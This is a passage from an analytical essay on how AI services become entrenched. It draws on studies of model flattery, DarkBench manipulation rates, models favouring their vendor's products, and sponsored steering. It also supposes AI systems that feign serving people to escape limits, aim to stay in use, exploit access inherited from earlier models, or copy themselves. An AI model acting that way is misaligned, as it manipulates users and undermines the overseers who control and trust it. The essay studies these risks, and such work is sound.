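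The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels have since revived the debate. They distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people control which systems reproduce, from ecosystem scenarios, in which nobody does. Boudry welcomes the distinction in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), but thinks an AI ecosystem is further off than they suggest. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answer in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that breeding can also go wrong, because people judge complex systems by their behaviour and may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Tests can miss entrenchment too, since a two-month trial of a triage service can measure its accuracy but not what the insurer will have built on it by year six. Rana and Singh argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (2026) that regulators can't use the distinction until someone turns it into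 measurable thresholds.

*Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, criticised Hendrycks for offering verbal arguments where a formal model would have been more useful. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) presents such a model, in which people can slow the spread of harmful AI systems by limiting their deployment, computing power or training. A self-directed system can escape these limits by giving up some growth to appear to serve people's interests, or to spread through channels that people don't control. In the simplest case, the type of system that grows fastest after these losses wins.

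A fine for lock-in can favour vendors that only appear to let customers leave. Suppose vendors that make leaving easy grow by 4% a year, and vendors that openly lock customers in would grow by 10%, but a fine reduces this to 2%. Other vendors satisfy the regulator by adding an export button that produces files no rival can use, and they grow by 7%, faster than either of the other groups. To prevent this, the regulator would have to check whether customers can actually move their work.

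### Goals in the firm and in the model

A service that seems to have become hard to remove by accident may have been made that way on purpose. Suppose a triage service uses category codes that are incompatible with rivals' software. Its managers may have chosen the codes to keep customers from leaving. Or they may have chosen them for convenience, while vendors with standard codes lost customers and closed, in which case selection alone would explain the lock-in. In principle, a model that helped design the software could also have chosen the codes because it aimed to stay in use.

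Different evidence would support each explanation. Internal documents might show the managers' reasons. If selection alone were responsible, the odd codes should date from before anyone knew they helped retention, and the vendors that failed should have used codes that were more standard. Researchers could look for a goal in the model by telling it in some tests that a replacement was coming and checking whether its design choices changed.

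Companies' product tests can combine a goal with selection. Suppose the vendor shows half its customers the reasons for each score and the other half only the score. Those who see only scores renew more often, because their staff gradually lose the ability to disagree. The managers, who want renewals, keep that version without finding out why it did better, though nobody wanted the insurer's staff to lose their judgement. This combination is probably more common than selection alone, since companies watch renewals closely. Entrenchment may therefore depend on a goal of the firm even when the service itself has none.

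Training is another kind of selection. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes it as the most obvious selection pressure on today's leading models, and suggests that how users and developers replace models after release could matter more in future. Training a model on people's approval makes it more likely to give the kinds of answers they rate highly. If these include answers that make people rely on the model, training will encourage those too.

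Flattery is the best-studied example. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. In two experiments, 1,604 participants rated flattering answers as better, trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. Training on approval could therefore increase reliance, although people who are willing to use a model again may still be able to stop.

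Flattery can also put people off. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reported that many ChatGPT users found it irritating, and that about 1.4% of the discussion it studied concerned something like addiction. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering. The company said a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. OpenAI acted like a breeder rejecting a trait that training had favoured, as Boudry and Friederich would expect. But flattery is easy to notice, and a gradual loss of judgement among customers might not prompt anyone to withdraw an update.

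*Ask ChatGPT* (2025) calls flattery a tactic that AI companies use to retain users, but also says it probably comes from training on human feedback. A company can benefit from a side effect of training that it didn't plan, so the benefit is weak evidence that the company intended the flattery.

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models with 660 prompts designed to provoke manipulative answers. On the relevant prompts, the models favoured their own company or its products 29% of the time on average. They tried to create a sense of friendship 77% of the time, which the paper counts as a user-retention technique. Mistral 7B tried to create a sense of friendship in 93% of cases but showed favouritism in only 1%, so the two behaviours need not go together.

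The prompts were meant to bring out bad behaviour, so these rates don't apply to ordinary conversations. The models also date from 2024 or earlier. The test measured what the models wrote, not why they wrote it, so it can't establish Kran and colleagues' claim that some models are "explicitly designed" to favour their developers' products.

### Models that favour their vendor's products

A model that writes software can tie a customer to its vendor's other products. In *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models programming tasks that needed an outside service, such as file storage or translation. In each of 20 scenarios, several companies offered a suitable service. Ten of the models each had ties to one of these companies, such as Google, Amazon or Microsoft (OpenAI's partner). The other three, from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, had no such ties and served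 as controls.

Catal and colleagues measured

bias = p_model − p_controls

where p_model is how often a model chose the company it had ties to, and p_controls is how often the controls chose that company. If an Amazon model picked Amazon 60% of the time and the controls did so 50% of the time, the bias would be 10 percentage points. Subtracting the controls' choices removes some of the effect of a service simply being popular.

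In 15,600 short pieces of code, six of the ten models showed a statistically significant bias towards their own company. The bias was largest for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 18.8 points, followed by Amazon's Nova Pro at 12.2. But Gemini 2.5 Pro chose Google less often than the controls did.

The bias was stronger when models worked as agents and wrote whole projects of ten files. All seven affiliated models tested this way favoured their own company, Gemini 2.5 Flash by 39.2 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 16.3. Showing the models a list of alternatives didn't reliably reduce the bias. It lowered Nova Pro's from 51.0 points to 10.6 but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 13.1 to 19.6.

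Early choices also tended to persist. Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google in the first file of 75.6% of its projects. In those projects, Google's share of the four later files, which had unrelated tasks, was 90.3%. Some of that would have happened anyway, because the model chose Google so often. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus gives clearer evidence of persistence. It started with Alibaba in only 4.5% of projects but then stayed with it 77.8% of the time, though that figure comes from only about nine projects. A human programmer might also stay with one company for good reasons, such as having one bill and one set of passwords.

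Catal and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence of intent. If Google had a policy of promoting its services through its models, its two models would probably not differ so much on short tasks. Google's models may simply have seen more of Google's documentation in training. Whatever the cause, a customer who accepts code that relies on Google's services will find it harder to leave. If developers publish that code and vendors train later models on it, those models could inherit the bias.

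Other studies have found favouritism that doesn't depend on who made the model. *The Invisible Hand* (2025) reports that models favour certain service providers and sometimes replace the service in a user's code without being asked. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) found that models tend to recommend established brands, but that authoritative-sounding claims, even invented clinical evidence, could reliably overcome this preference in head-to-head comparisons. Established AI vendors might benefit from this tendency when customers ask a model which service to buy, but persuasive marketing could also help their rivals.

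*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which models and people chose between texts. Five models preferred GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while people preferred them only 36% of the time. The models' extra preference for their own writing was just 1.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The study's author discloses a business interest in the question, but anyone can recompute the results from public data. A taste shared by different models would do little to tie a company to one vendor. But if companies used models to choose between suppliers' proposals, suppliers who wrote their own would be at a disadvantage, which would increase dependence on AI services in general.

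### Who could use the position later

An entrenched service may have no goals, but its position could be useful to someone who does, most obviously the vendor. The vendor can raise its price once customers are locked in, and it can change what the service recommends. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested twelve models whose operators' instructions steered them towards sponsored products. Ten open-source models recommended the sponsored option 47% of the time on average, and two OpenAI models did so 53% of the time. When users added a short request for a comparison, the rates fell to 1% and zero respectively. This shows that an operator can easily redirect a model that people already use for advice, and that users can resist if they know to ask for a comparison. The insurer couldn't do this, because its triage service returns only a score and a code.

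Governments have already used their power over AI vendors. The Pentagon threatened to make Anthropic supply Claude without its restrictions, and American export controls made Claude Fable 5 unavailable to its customers for 19 days. A 19-day interruption in year six would leave the insurer with more than 60,000 unsorted claims, so even the threat of one would put pressure on it. These cases show that a government can control or interrupt a service, but they don't show a government using one to influence or spy on the organisations that rely on it.

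Intruders can exploit the access that customers give to trusted software. In 2020 investigators discovered that hackers had hidden malicious code in an update to Orion, a network-monitoring program made by the American company SolarWinds. Up to 18,000 customers, including several US government agencies, installed the update. These customers had bought Orion for ordinary reasons, and the hackers used the access those customers had given it.

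An intruder could do something similar by altering the triage service to send 400 fraudulent claims a year, worth £5,000 each, straight to payment. The insurer would lose £2 million a year. If inspectors checked a random 1% of claims, they would see only four of the 400 on average. The forty employees who once read every file would have had a better chance of noticing a pattern.

Later models routinely take over the positions of earlier ones. Kim's study of retired models found that most projects moved to a newer model from the same vendor. The new model usually receives the old one's connections and passwords, along with some of the trust customers had in the old model. If the new model sought influence, like the systems that worry Christiano, it could start with access it had not earned.

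The evidence that a later model would exploit this is less direct. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or exploited security weaknesses to do so. These experiments show capability, but don't show that a model has used a position it inherited from an earlier one. The insurer can test a new version on old claims, but a model that behaved well until it had something to gain would pass. The insurer could limit the damage by giving each new version only the access it needs to score claims, and by requiring a person to approve large payments.
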